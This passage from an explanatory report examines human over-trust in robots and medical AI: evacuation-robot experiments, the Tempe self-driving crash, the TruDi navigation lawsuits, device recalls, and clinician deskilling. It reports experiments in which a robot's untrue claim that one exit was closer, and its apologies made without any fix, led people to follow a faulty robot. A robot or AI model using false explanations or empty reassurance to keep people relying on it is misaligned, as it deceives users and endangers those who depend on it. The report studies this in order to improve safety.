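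Together, the two simulations suggest that whether people follow a faulty robot depends on the alternatives they can see. After the robot had made a mistake, 60% of people followed it when neither exit was in view, 24% when a sign pointed to another exit, and 12% when a crowd ran the other way. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different robots and time limits. It does fit the Georgia Tech result, since most people in that building did not notice the marked exit.

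Following a crowd is not necessarily wiser than following a robot. In the simulation, both exits were equally far away, and the crowd had no better information than the robot did. In real fires, crowds can cause deaths by converging on one door, which is one reason to build guide robots. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, also notes that many people ignore alarms, and that rescuers found some still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. He therefore recommends that evacuation robots look and act like authority figures, but only if their developers have shown that the robots will do no harm. This condition is very important because people who obey such a robot will also obey it when its map is wrong.

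People follow a robot much more readily when it is physically in front of them. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people in a real building, and about 95% followed the robot's guidance to a distant exit they did not know well. In a similar test in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people did so. The robot in that test had first led them to their room without any staged mistake, so the result shows how people treat a robot that has given them no reason for doubt.

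Wagner's group has not yet tested a faulty robot in a real building with a crowd going the other way. Wagner wrote in 2021 that his laboratory had mixed results when it used physical experiments to check its simulations. One likely reason, given by Nayyar and Wagner (2023) in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, is that a simulation may not provoke the same gut reaction as a real emergency. Someone at a home computer also has time to notice a sign that a person in smoke might miss.

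Virtual reality could offer a compromise. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, describe a headset version of the evacuation experiment in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated fire or shooting. Participants might follow the robot because they think they have to, so before the emergency it tells them that they can leave by any exit, and has them choose one and lead the way out.

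Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, added a condition in which the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, to show what people do without guidance. When it stays on, the robot tries to lead them past nearby exits and towards the gunman. They report that participants took the situation seriously and behaved much as people had in the physical experiments, but do not say how many followed the robot. The 2022 paper describes the group's earlier work as having "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to over-trust evacuation robots. That claim is too strong, because only six people in the evidence as a whole received clearly bad directions in a real building.

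### Odd requests and children's exoskeletons

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would follow strange requests from a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. The 40 participants met the robot in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, according to the university's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*. The robot asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot and log into a password-protected laptop.

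People who had seen the robot malfunction rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as willing to do what it asked. As in Gaube's experiment with radiologists, people's opinion of the machine had little influence on whether they followed it. Compliance did depend on the request, especially on whether its effects could be undone, which suggests that participants were thinking about the consequences. They may also have assumed that the letters were props and that the researchers would not mind about the plant.

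In a 2017 experiment by Serena Booth and colleagues, the participants did not know they were being studied. A robot asked students to let it into a secure building shortly after they had received a security warning. Wagner's slides report that 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse for entering. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The robot had not shown any fault, so the study did not test whether people follow a robot after it makes an error. But it does show that people comply with robots outside the laboratory, and that they may do so even when they have thought of a good reason not to.

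Evidence about medical robots comes mostly from what people say they would do. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed parents of children with movement disorders about robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn to help with walking. The children were nine years old on average. According to Wagner's slides, 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run while wearing the device, and 62% said they would typically trust their child to handle risky situations.

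A parent over-trusts an exoskeleton if they expect it to cope with climbing when it is designed only for walking on level ground. But the 55% may include parents who expected their nine-year-old to try these things whether or not the device allowed it, which would be realistic. The 62% figure measures trust in the child rather than in the device. Neither figure measures how closely parents would watch a child wearing the device, or whether they would step in after the device had stumbled once. An observational study could answer both questions, for example by recording how far parents stand from the child in the first week and in the tenth.

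The evacuation experiments give some idea of how far such statements can differ from behaviour. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) asked people after a simulated emergency whether they had chosen to use the robot's guidance. While 47% said yes, only about 31% had ended up in the corridor the robot pointed to. Some had probably started following the robot and then changed their minds, since recorded tracks in these simulations show people doing that.

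Other results are more favorable to questionnaires. Robinette and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which people's decisions to follow the robot correlated strongly with whether they said they had trusted it (0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement). Patton and Wickens found a much weaker average link between trust and dependence. Timing may explain the difference. People in the evacuation studies reported their trust after deciding whether to follow, so they may have chosen an answer that justified the decision. Parents surveyed about a device their child has never worn have not yet made a decision that they could want to justify.

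### The test car in Tempe

The best-documented death involving a person supervising a robot occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

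The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman. It went on to classify her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, so that the car would not brake for false alarms. |
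| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking down, looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounded and the car began to slow. |

The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

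The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of adequate means to deal with their complacency. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one some months earlier. It had recordings of its operators at work but rarely reviewed them. It also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB traced these failings to a poor safety culture. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the operator's misuse of the automation followed the company's abuse of it, since managers had designed a job that depended on constant attention and then removed most of what might have helped the operator sustain it.

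In the flight simulations, people whose only task was to watch the gauges were very good at catching the program's failures. The operator in Tempe also had little to do but watch, and she took up a second task on her own. Watching a car drive itself correctly for an hour or two is presumably much duller than a 30-minute experiment, so the laboratory result may not hold for a whole shift.

The crash clearly involved over-reliance. The car was wrong, the operator had left the driving to it, the danger was visible in time, and her inattention contributed to the death. It is harder to establish whether she also over-trusted the car. She may have believed it would stop for a pedestrian, or she may have known it was an unfinished prototype and looked at her phone because she was bored and nobody was checking. The NTSB's word "complacency" covers both possibilities, but they call for different remedies.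 Accurate information about the car's failures might have helped in the first case. The second called for a colleague in the next seat or a supervisor who watched the recordings.

A louder alarm would not have helped in either case. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to react, so the operator could protect the pedestrian only by noticing her before the car gave any warning. A clinician supervising a moving robot has the same problem whenever the robot's warning comes too late for a person to stop it.

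### How trust recovers after an error

A single visible error can make most people stop following a robot, as the fall from 71% to 24% in the simulated office shows. Even so, 36% of those who had been on the detour said the robot had guided them well, so some either did not notice the fault or did not mind it.

Robinette and colleagues then tested whether a short message could regain people's trust. After the detour, a speech bubble above the robot showed an apology ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or a promise to guide better next time. Some participants saw the message as soon as they reached the meeting room, and others saw a similar one during the emergency, while deciding whether to follow the robot. Another group saw the statement "This exit is closer" during the emergency.

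The early messages made no clear difference. All three messages shown during the emergency restored the share of people who followed the robot to about the level for one that had never made a mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the words mattered, not just the movement on the screen. Wagner's slides describe a further test of four message timings, in which the share who followed ranged from 23% with the earliest message to 70% with the latest.

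The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies could have been chance, with 34 people in each group. The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the message, so the results apply to people who read it and took it in, which a hurried nurse might not do.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may seem empty because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" commits the robot to something definite. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that people act on the most recent thing they have read.

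Explanations can also persuade people to follow a robot that has made a mistake. In the 2020 experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, the robot led people in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. After an alarm sounded, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. The researchers varied the message it displayed, with about 60 people in each condition.

| Message | Share who followed the robot |
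|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" has the form of an explanation but contains no information. The researchers borrowed the idea from a 1970s experiment in which Ellen Langer found that people comply more with requests phrased this way. The increase from 12% to 25% is consistent with that effect but was not statistically significant, and neither was the increase for the bare request. Only the last two messages were clearly more effective than silence. The figure for silence came from the group's earlier experiment, so those participants were not randomly assigned alongside the others.

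The most effective explanation, that one exit was closer, was untrue because both exits were the same distance away. Participants could not easily have checked this in the 40 seconds or so they had. "This exit is closer" had also worked in the earlier study, where the distances were roughly equal. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation describing the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than the short one (39% against 42%) and delayed them by about seven seconds.

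All of these messages restored people's reliance on the robot without fixing it. If the robot's software has not changed, its promise is no evidence of how likely it is to fail again. A user who returns to it because of the promise therefore relies on it as much as before the error, but with less reason to trust it. A manufacturer who wants people to keep using a device would count this as success, but if an apology leads a nurse to go back to a faulty lifting robot, the patient could be worse off than if the robot had not apologized.

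The kind of failure also matters. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) found that the effect of a repair strategy on people's trust in a robot depended on how the original violation was framed. Similarly, in one study of trust between people that Robinette and colleagues describe, people forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, but did not forgive deliberate deception.

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, whereas hospital staff may work with the same robot for years and see whether it does what it says it will. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* includes one of the few longer studies, in which six people met a Care-O-bot 4, a robot assistant, repeatedly over three weeks. Repeated contact should make truthful apologies more useful and empty ones less effective, because each new error gives the user another reason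 to discount the empty ones. In one message from Wagner's slides, the robot says it had trouble seeing the room but has fixed its camera. A user who later watches it find the right room has some evidence that this was true.

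## What has gone wrong in operating rooms and at the bedside?

A surgeon working deep inside the nose often cannot see the tip of the instrument and has to rely on a screen to locate it. Two patients who had strokes after such operations have sued over an AI-enabled navigation system. Their cases show how hard it is to tell whether an injury came from the machine, its user, or the user's trust in it.

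### How surgical navigation works

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, and only thin bone separates them from the eyes and the brain. The deepest, the sphenoid sinus, lies beside the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The bone between this sinus and the arteries is less than a millimetre thick in places. The surgeon looks through an endoscope, a narrow tube with a camera, but bone, blood or the surgical instrument itself can hide the instrument's tip.

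The consultancy Innolitics hosts a copy of the FDA's 2023 clearance summary for version 3 of the TruDi Navigation System, which is made for this kind of surgery. The system works in four steps:

1. The team loads a CT or MR scan taken before the operation.
2. Someone touches reference points on the patient's face with a probe, so that the computer can line up the scan with the patient. This step is called *registration*.
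3. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip. The computer calculates the tip's position from this current.
4. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets the computer correct for head movement.

The surgeon sees the instrument's live position on an old scan, which still shows bone that was removed ten minutes ago.

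The accuracy specification is a root-mean-square error of 2 mm (an average that gives extra weight to large errors). In simulated use, the average error was 1.2 mm. Both figures exceed the thickness of the thinnest bone beside the carotid artery, so even a system that meets its specification cannot show the surgeon which side of that bone the tip is on. All the measurements came from bench tests, because the FDA did not consider clinical data necessary.

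Much larger errors can also occur. The FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) warned surgeons that errors in systems of this general type had led to deaths and serious injuries. Possible causes included software faults, damaged hardware, incompatible instruments, poor registration, tissue that had shifted since the scan, and users' setup mistakes. The FDA still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

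A navigation system cannot immediately detect that the patient tracker has slipped, so the instrument's icon may keep moving smoothly across the scan even though its position is wrong. The FDA therefore advised surgeons to check accuracy repeatedly during an operation by placing the instrument's tip on a landmark they can identify and comparing its actual position with the one on the screen. If the positions still do not match after troubleshooting, the surgeon should stop relying on the system.

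### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had been selling TruDi for about three years when it added machine learning in 2021. Acclarent (2021) announced two new features, TruSeg and TruPath, and said the technology would simplify planning and give feedback during operations. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

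Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

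Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. That does not mean that the operations became nine times as dangerous, because

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often, and hospitals became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold without any change in the risk to each patient. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations or the share of problems that went unreported. The agency also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and recalls or lawsuits can prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can use it to calculate the rate of problems per operation.

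Both stroke patients who sued had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph had hers in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that the injury led to a blood clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the procedure with the same surgeon in May 2023. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day.

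Fernihough's suit also alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. An outline that overlaps 80% of an expert's might be quite usable, but software that misplaced one artery in five would be dangerous. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit or establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, according to federal payment records.

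Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were still under way in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) also covers Ralph's operation but adds little independent evidence, since the date of surgery comes from a court filing and the rest from the Reuters article.

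### Model, hardware or user?

Before suing Acclarent, Ralph asked a court to let her question a company representative, because she did not know who was responsible for her injury. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), a Texas appeals court ruling, lists the explanations she wanted to investigate: the surgeon might have been negligent, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread or failed to pass on information, or the navigation device might have been defective, particularly in its use of AI. The court refused her request on procedural grounds and did not consider what had caused the injury.

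Her lawyer told the court that, according to the surgeon's own records, he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, the surgeon was wrong about where the instrument was, but the statement doesn't explain why.

The magnetic system tracks the instrument, as it did before 2021, and the AI features that Acclarent described do not. An error by the machine-learning model would therefore most likely misplace the anatomy or the path, not the instrument. For example, the software might include part of the artery in its outline of the sphenoid sinus. A fault in the hardware or its calibration would instead put the instrument's icon in the wrong place on a correct scan. This distinction relies on the company's public description, and the update that added the AI could also have changed other parts of the software.

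| Problem | What the surgeon would see | Would touching a known landmark reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Tip in the right place, but anatomy or path drawn wrongly | Probably not, because the tip's position is correct |
| Hardware, calibration or registration fault | Tip icon in the wrong place | Usually, if the surgeon uses the same instrument for the check |
| User did not cross-check | Either of the above | The surgeon did not try |

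The last row is compatible with the other two, because a missing cross-check harms the patient only if something else has already gone wrong. That earlier error may also be the user's, such as careless registration. To catch a model error, the surgeon would have to compare the software's outline with the scan beneath it. According to the 2023 clearance summary, version 3 added manual editing of these outlines, but the FDA cleared that version after both operations.

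Three recalls of TruDi equipment involved the accuracy of the displayed position, and none of the public recall records mentions AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 systems that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The company warned that this could lead to a fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The FDA attributed the fault to a change in software design, and customers had to stop using the curette with the system until they installed a new version.

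The later two recalls were due to hardware. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, 0 Degrees* (2024) reproduces the record for 265 suction instruments whose incorrect calibration could also make the displayed tip position differ from the real one. In October 2025, Integra recalled 1,198 instrument adapters because the system might not meet its accuracy specification when certain versions of the adapter and patient tracker were used together, according to a copy of the record at RegDataLab (2025).

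The curette fault could have misled even a careful surgeon, who might have checked the system with a different instrument, found the display accurate, and then picked up the curette. Lee and See's functional specificity applies literally here, because the display could deserve trust for one tool and not for another.

All three recalls came after Ralph's and Fernihough's operations. They show that some TruDi equipment could display a wrong position, but not that it did so in either case. They also don't rule out errors by the AI. A curette displayed in the wrong place is easy to demonstrate in a bench test, but the AI might draw an artery wrongly only in certain patients, and a surgeon who trusted the outline might never learn that it was wrong.

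Navigation displays from other companies have also gone wrong for reasons other than a model error. In 2021, Medtronic found that its software for brain biopsies could show the needle in the wrong position, which the FDA attributed to software design. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall NavLock Blue Tracker* (2020) attributes the incorrect assembly of another Medtronic product to employee error. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described an FDA review of 196 reports about Medtronic navigation equipment, 28 of which mentioned another company's instruments. The reports included two deaths, both among those 28, but contained too little information for the FDA to tell whether the instruments had contributed.

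In the TruDi cases, the public evidence does not establish that the device was wrong during the operation, which is the first requirement for over-trust. An investigator would need to know what the screen showed, where the instrument tip really was, whether the surgeon had checked the displayed position against a landmark, and how accurate the surgeon expected the device to be. The clearance summary lists the archiving of patient data as unsupported in version 2, so some of this information may never have been saved. Other evidence is under a court's protective order, though the lawsuits may eventually make some of it public.

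### Counting reports across devices

Reuters also searched the FDA's reports for other AI-enabled devices. It found at least 1,401 reports from between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of those reports, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The true number of AI failures could be higher or lower than 115. A software problem doesn't always involve machine learning, as with the TruDi curette. But a nurse who reports that a monitor missed an abnormal heartbeat may not mention software, even if a model caused the error. The FDA's list of devices is also incomplete. The agency cautions that its reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame by themselves.

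Over-reliance is especially likely to go unreported. Clinicians can report a wrong output if they catch it, but if they accept it, they may notice only that the patient got worse. In one report, someone who had evidently caught a mistake complained that Sonio Detect, software that labels structures on prenatal ultrasound scans, associated them with the wrong body parts. The report did not mention harm to any patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

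Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors are a more ambiguous case. These implants record the heart's rhythm, and AI analyses the recordings. Medtronic says the AI has greatly reduced false alerts while keeping true ones. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that only one of the 16 involved a missed abnormal rhythm, and that some of the others came from data display problems.

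"User confusion" could mean several things. A cardiologist might have over-trusted the monitor by assuming that no alert meant no abnormal rhythm. But the cardiologist might equally have looked for the recording and failed to find it on a badly arranged screen. That would be a use error without over-trust, and the remedy would be a better screen. Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, so it is unclear how many of the 16 belong in either group.

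Recall rates are easier to calculate than incident rates because the FDA knows how many products it has authorised. A 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Reuters reports that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

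Early recalls suggest that manufacturers are finding problems in use that they could have found before selling the device. They may also reflect how software is maintained, since a company can find and fix a software fault quickly, and the fix may count as a recall, as it did for the curette. A recall also counts the same whether a device has reached a hundred patients or a million. The study gives some reason to be wary of newly authorised AI-enabled devices, but it does not measure how often they injure people.

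### Modes and handovers

A navigation display informs the surgeon, who still moves the instrument. Insulin pumps and surgical robots act on the patient directly, so they can go wrong in other ways too.

In *mode confusion*, the user is mistaken about what the machine is currently set to do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described it among airline pilots in the 1990s, as cockpit automation gained more modes and could change some of them without a command from the pilot. On a common type of surgical robot, the hand controls normally move the instruments, but they move the camera while the surgeon holds down a certain pedal. A surgeon who wrongly thinks the pedal is down will move an instrument inside the patient while trying to get a better view. This can happen even to a surgeon who has an accurate idea of how well the robot performs in each mode.

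Automated insulin pumps have a similar problem, often while the user is asleep. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, was the first pump on the US market to adjust its background insulin automatically using glucose sensor readings. It used conventional control formulas instead of machine learning, but a learning system would face the same difficulty. The pump could leave automatic mode, for example if it lost the sensor's readings for too long, and return to delivering insulin at preset rates. A user who missed the alert and believed that the pump was still adjusting the dose would wait for a correction that the pump would not make. Users can also make the opposite mistake of injecting more insulin by hand when the pump has already increased the dose, and the two doses together can push glucose far too low.

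*Late handover* means that the machine returns control when little time is left to act. The MiniMed 670G also left automatic mode if it had been delivering insulin at its maximum rate for four hours. That limit was a sensible safeguard, since a pump that has run at its maximum for that long without success probably has a fault it cannot fix. But by then the user's glucose might have been high for most of the night.

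Taking over does not immediately give the user full control, either. Injected insulin keeps working for several hours, so someone who stops the pump because their glucose is falling must still deal with the insulin already in their body. They may have an hour to eat something sugary, provided the alarm wakes them, whereas the operator in the Tempe crash got her warning a fifth of a second before impact.

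Surgical teams also sometimes have to stop using a robot mid-operation. In 2016, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues published a study of 10,624 FDA reports about robotic surgery, covering 14 years and including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. In about 7% of the reports, the team had to abandon the robot and finish the operation by other means. These robots followed the surgeon's hand movements, so the surgeon knew what the instruments had just been doing. A surgeon who takes over from an autonomous robot might have to work that out first.

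*Losing track of the situation* makes every handover harder. Suppose the thin tube that carries insulin under the skin comes loose during the night. Glucose rises, and the pump responds by increasing the dose, which leaks onto the skin. The screen shows high glucose and plenty of insulin, as if the pump were already treating a high that is slow to come down. As with a faulty glucose sensor, the user has to look beyond the screen to find the problem, this time by checking where the tube enters the skin. People who have left their glucose to the pump for months may take longer to think of this than those who used to adjust every dose, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

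### Autonomous surgery

Some surgical machines already cut tissue by themselves, but they follow a plan that a surgeon approved in advance, as when a robot mills bone to fit an artificial joint. Soft tissue is harder because it moves and changes shape as the robot works. In 2022, a Johns Hopkins team led by Axel Krieger reported that its robot had stitched together the ends of severed bowel in live pigs, with a person supervising.

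In July 2025, Krieger and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that a newer robot, SRT-H, had carried out part of a gallbladder removal. It learned from recordings of people performing the task. One model used the camera images to select the next step and output it as a short instruction in words. A second model turned the instruction and the images into movements. If a movement went wrong, the first model could issue a correction.

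The team tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. SRT-H had to find the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, clip them and cut between the clips, in 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight without human help, taking about five minutes each and correcting itself an average of about six times per operation.

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 37%. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with breathing, so a living patient would present problems the robot did not face here. The result is still a major advance on robots that repeat a planned movement, because the gallbladders differed and SRT-H had to adapt to each one.

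Robots that decide for themselves where to clip and cut remain experimental. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes surgery as a lingering exception as AI spreads through medicine. Maestro, Agler's surgical example, moves only the camera. But regulators are already preparing for robots with more autonomy, and the FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots in 2026.

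A surgeon would presumably have to supervise the first such operations on patients. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon's most important task would be to check that the robot was about to clip the right duct. The gallbladder's duct joins the main bile duct, which drains the liver, and human surgeons sometimes mistake one for the other. Cutting the main duct causes a serious injury that may need major surgery to repair.

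At SRT-H's speed, 17 steps in five minutes leave about 18 seconds per step. The supervisor would have less time than that, because the robot's choice becomes visible only as the instrument approaches its target. The distance that the instrument travels before the supervisor can stop it is

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to react + time for the robot to stop)

Suppose a robot moves an instrument at 10 mm per second, and its supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to notice an error and 0.4 seconds to press a stop button. If the robot then takes 0.1 seconds to stop, the instrument travels 13 mm. The supervisor could not protect an artery 5 mm away unless the robot moved at less than about 4 mm per second or paused before it touched anything important. These numbers are illustrative, and a supervisor who has watched the robot succeed all morning would probably take longer than 0.8 seconds to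 notice an error.

SRT-H's ability to correct itself also makes supervision harder. A supervisor who stopped the robot at every false move would interrupt each operation about six times for errors it could have fixed alone. One who waited would have a second or so to tell whether the robot was about to correct an error or had not detected it. A surgeon watching all eight operations would have seen the robot make about 48 errors and recover from every one. That is evidence that waiting usually works, but it is also the kind of experience that led people in the flight simulations to stop checking.

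## Does experience protect users, or does long use erode their skill?

Skill in a task helps a person recognise a wrong move. For example, a surgeon who has removed a thousand gallbladders knows what the main bile duct looks like. Familiarity with a reliable device instead gives people reasons to stop looking for wrong moves, because a surgeon who has watched a robot do the same operation a thousand times has mainly learned that it rarely needs help.

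### Skill in the task and familiarity with the device

In every reading experiment that grouped readers by seniority, wrong advice hurt junior readers' performance more than senior readers'. In two of these experiments, it hardly affected the most senior readers.

Skill reduces these commission errors but does not eliminate them. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got fewer than half the cases right when the suggested category was wrong. In Gaube's first X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists followed both wrong suggestions.

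Years of practice are also a crude measure of skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise varies within one clinician's practice. A physician with 20 years in emergency medicine may never have seen a particular disease, and is close to a novice when a patient arrives with it. Seniority gives little protection against over-trust in such unfamiliar cases, where a device's advice is also most tempting.

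Familiarity with a device can have the opposite effect. In the flight simulation, people with the constant program fell further behind the others as the sessions went on. But clinicians also see many of a device's false alarms, so long use can teach them to ignore it. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every mark. Those in mid-career had learned over time to dismiss false marks, and most late-career endoscopists had stopped using the system because they found it distracting.

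These interviews are preliminary, and a much larger study had different results for senior endoscopists. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that when US veterans' hospitals introduced similar AI, the improvement in detection did not depend on how long ago the endoscopist had qualified.

Endoscopists who learn to dismiss the AI's false marks may still trust it too much when it marks nothing. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, so users learn less about misses from experience.

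### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about skill loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine running. But people keep a skill by using it, and the machine now does the routine work that operators used to practise on. After some years of monitoring, an operator who was once an expert may no longer be experienced.

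Suppose the wrist software signs off on the easy X-rays and passes the hardest 50 in every 1,000 to the physician. The physician must then read those 50 without also seeing ordinary wrists every day, which used to show them what normal looks like.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand. The plant depended on those skills, which later operators would have no chance to acquire. A very reliable system might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would practise least.

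Software that marks polyps takes away less than this, because the endoscopist still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel. But the endoscopist may get less practice at searching without help.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well endoscopists at four Polish centres searched for polyps without AI. The centres introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when staff were still getting used to the system.

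The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
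| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. Much of the change came from five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

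If the fall was real, it also affects how to interpret trials of the AI. A trial run entirely in the second period would have appeared to show that the AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the endoscopists had found more before the AI was introduced.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The largest known change was in workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that fatigue or lack of time could explain the result. The researchers had no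 data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, and patients from a waiting list may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

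The results with the AI on give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same detector raised detection by about a fifth, so if neither the endoscopists nor their patients had changed, detection with the AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%. If the endoscopists had only come to depend on the AI's marks, their results should have held up better on days when the AI was on. A shortfall both with and without the AI seems more likely to come from something that affected every colonoscopy, such as a crowded schedule. Skill loss is still possible, since an endoscopist who inspects the bowel less thoroughly may do so with or without AI.

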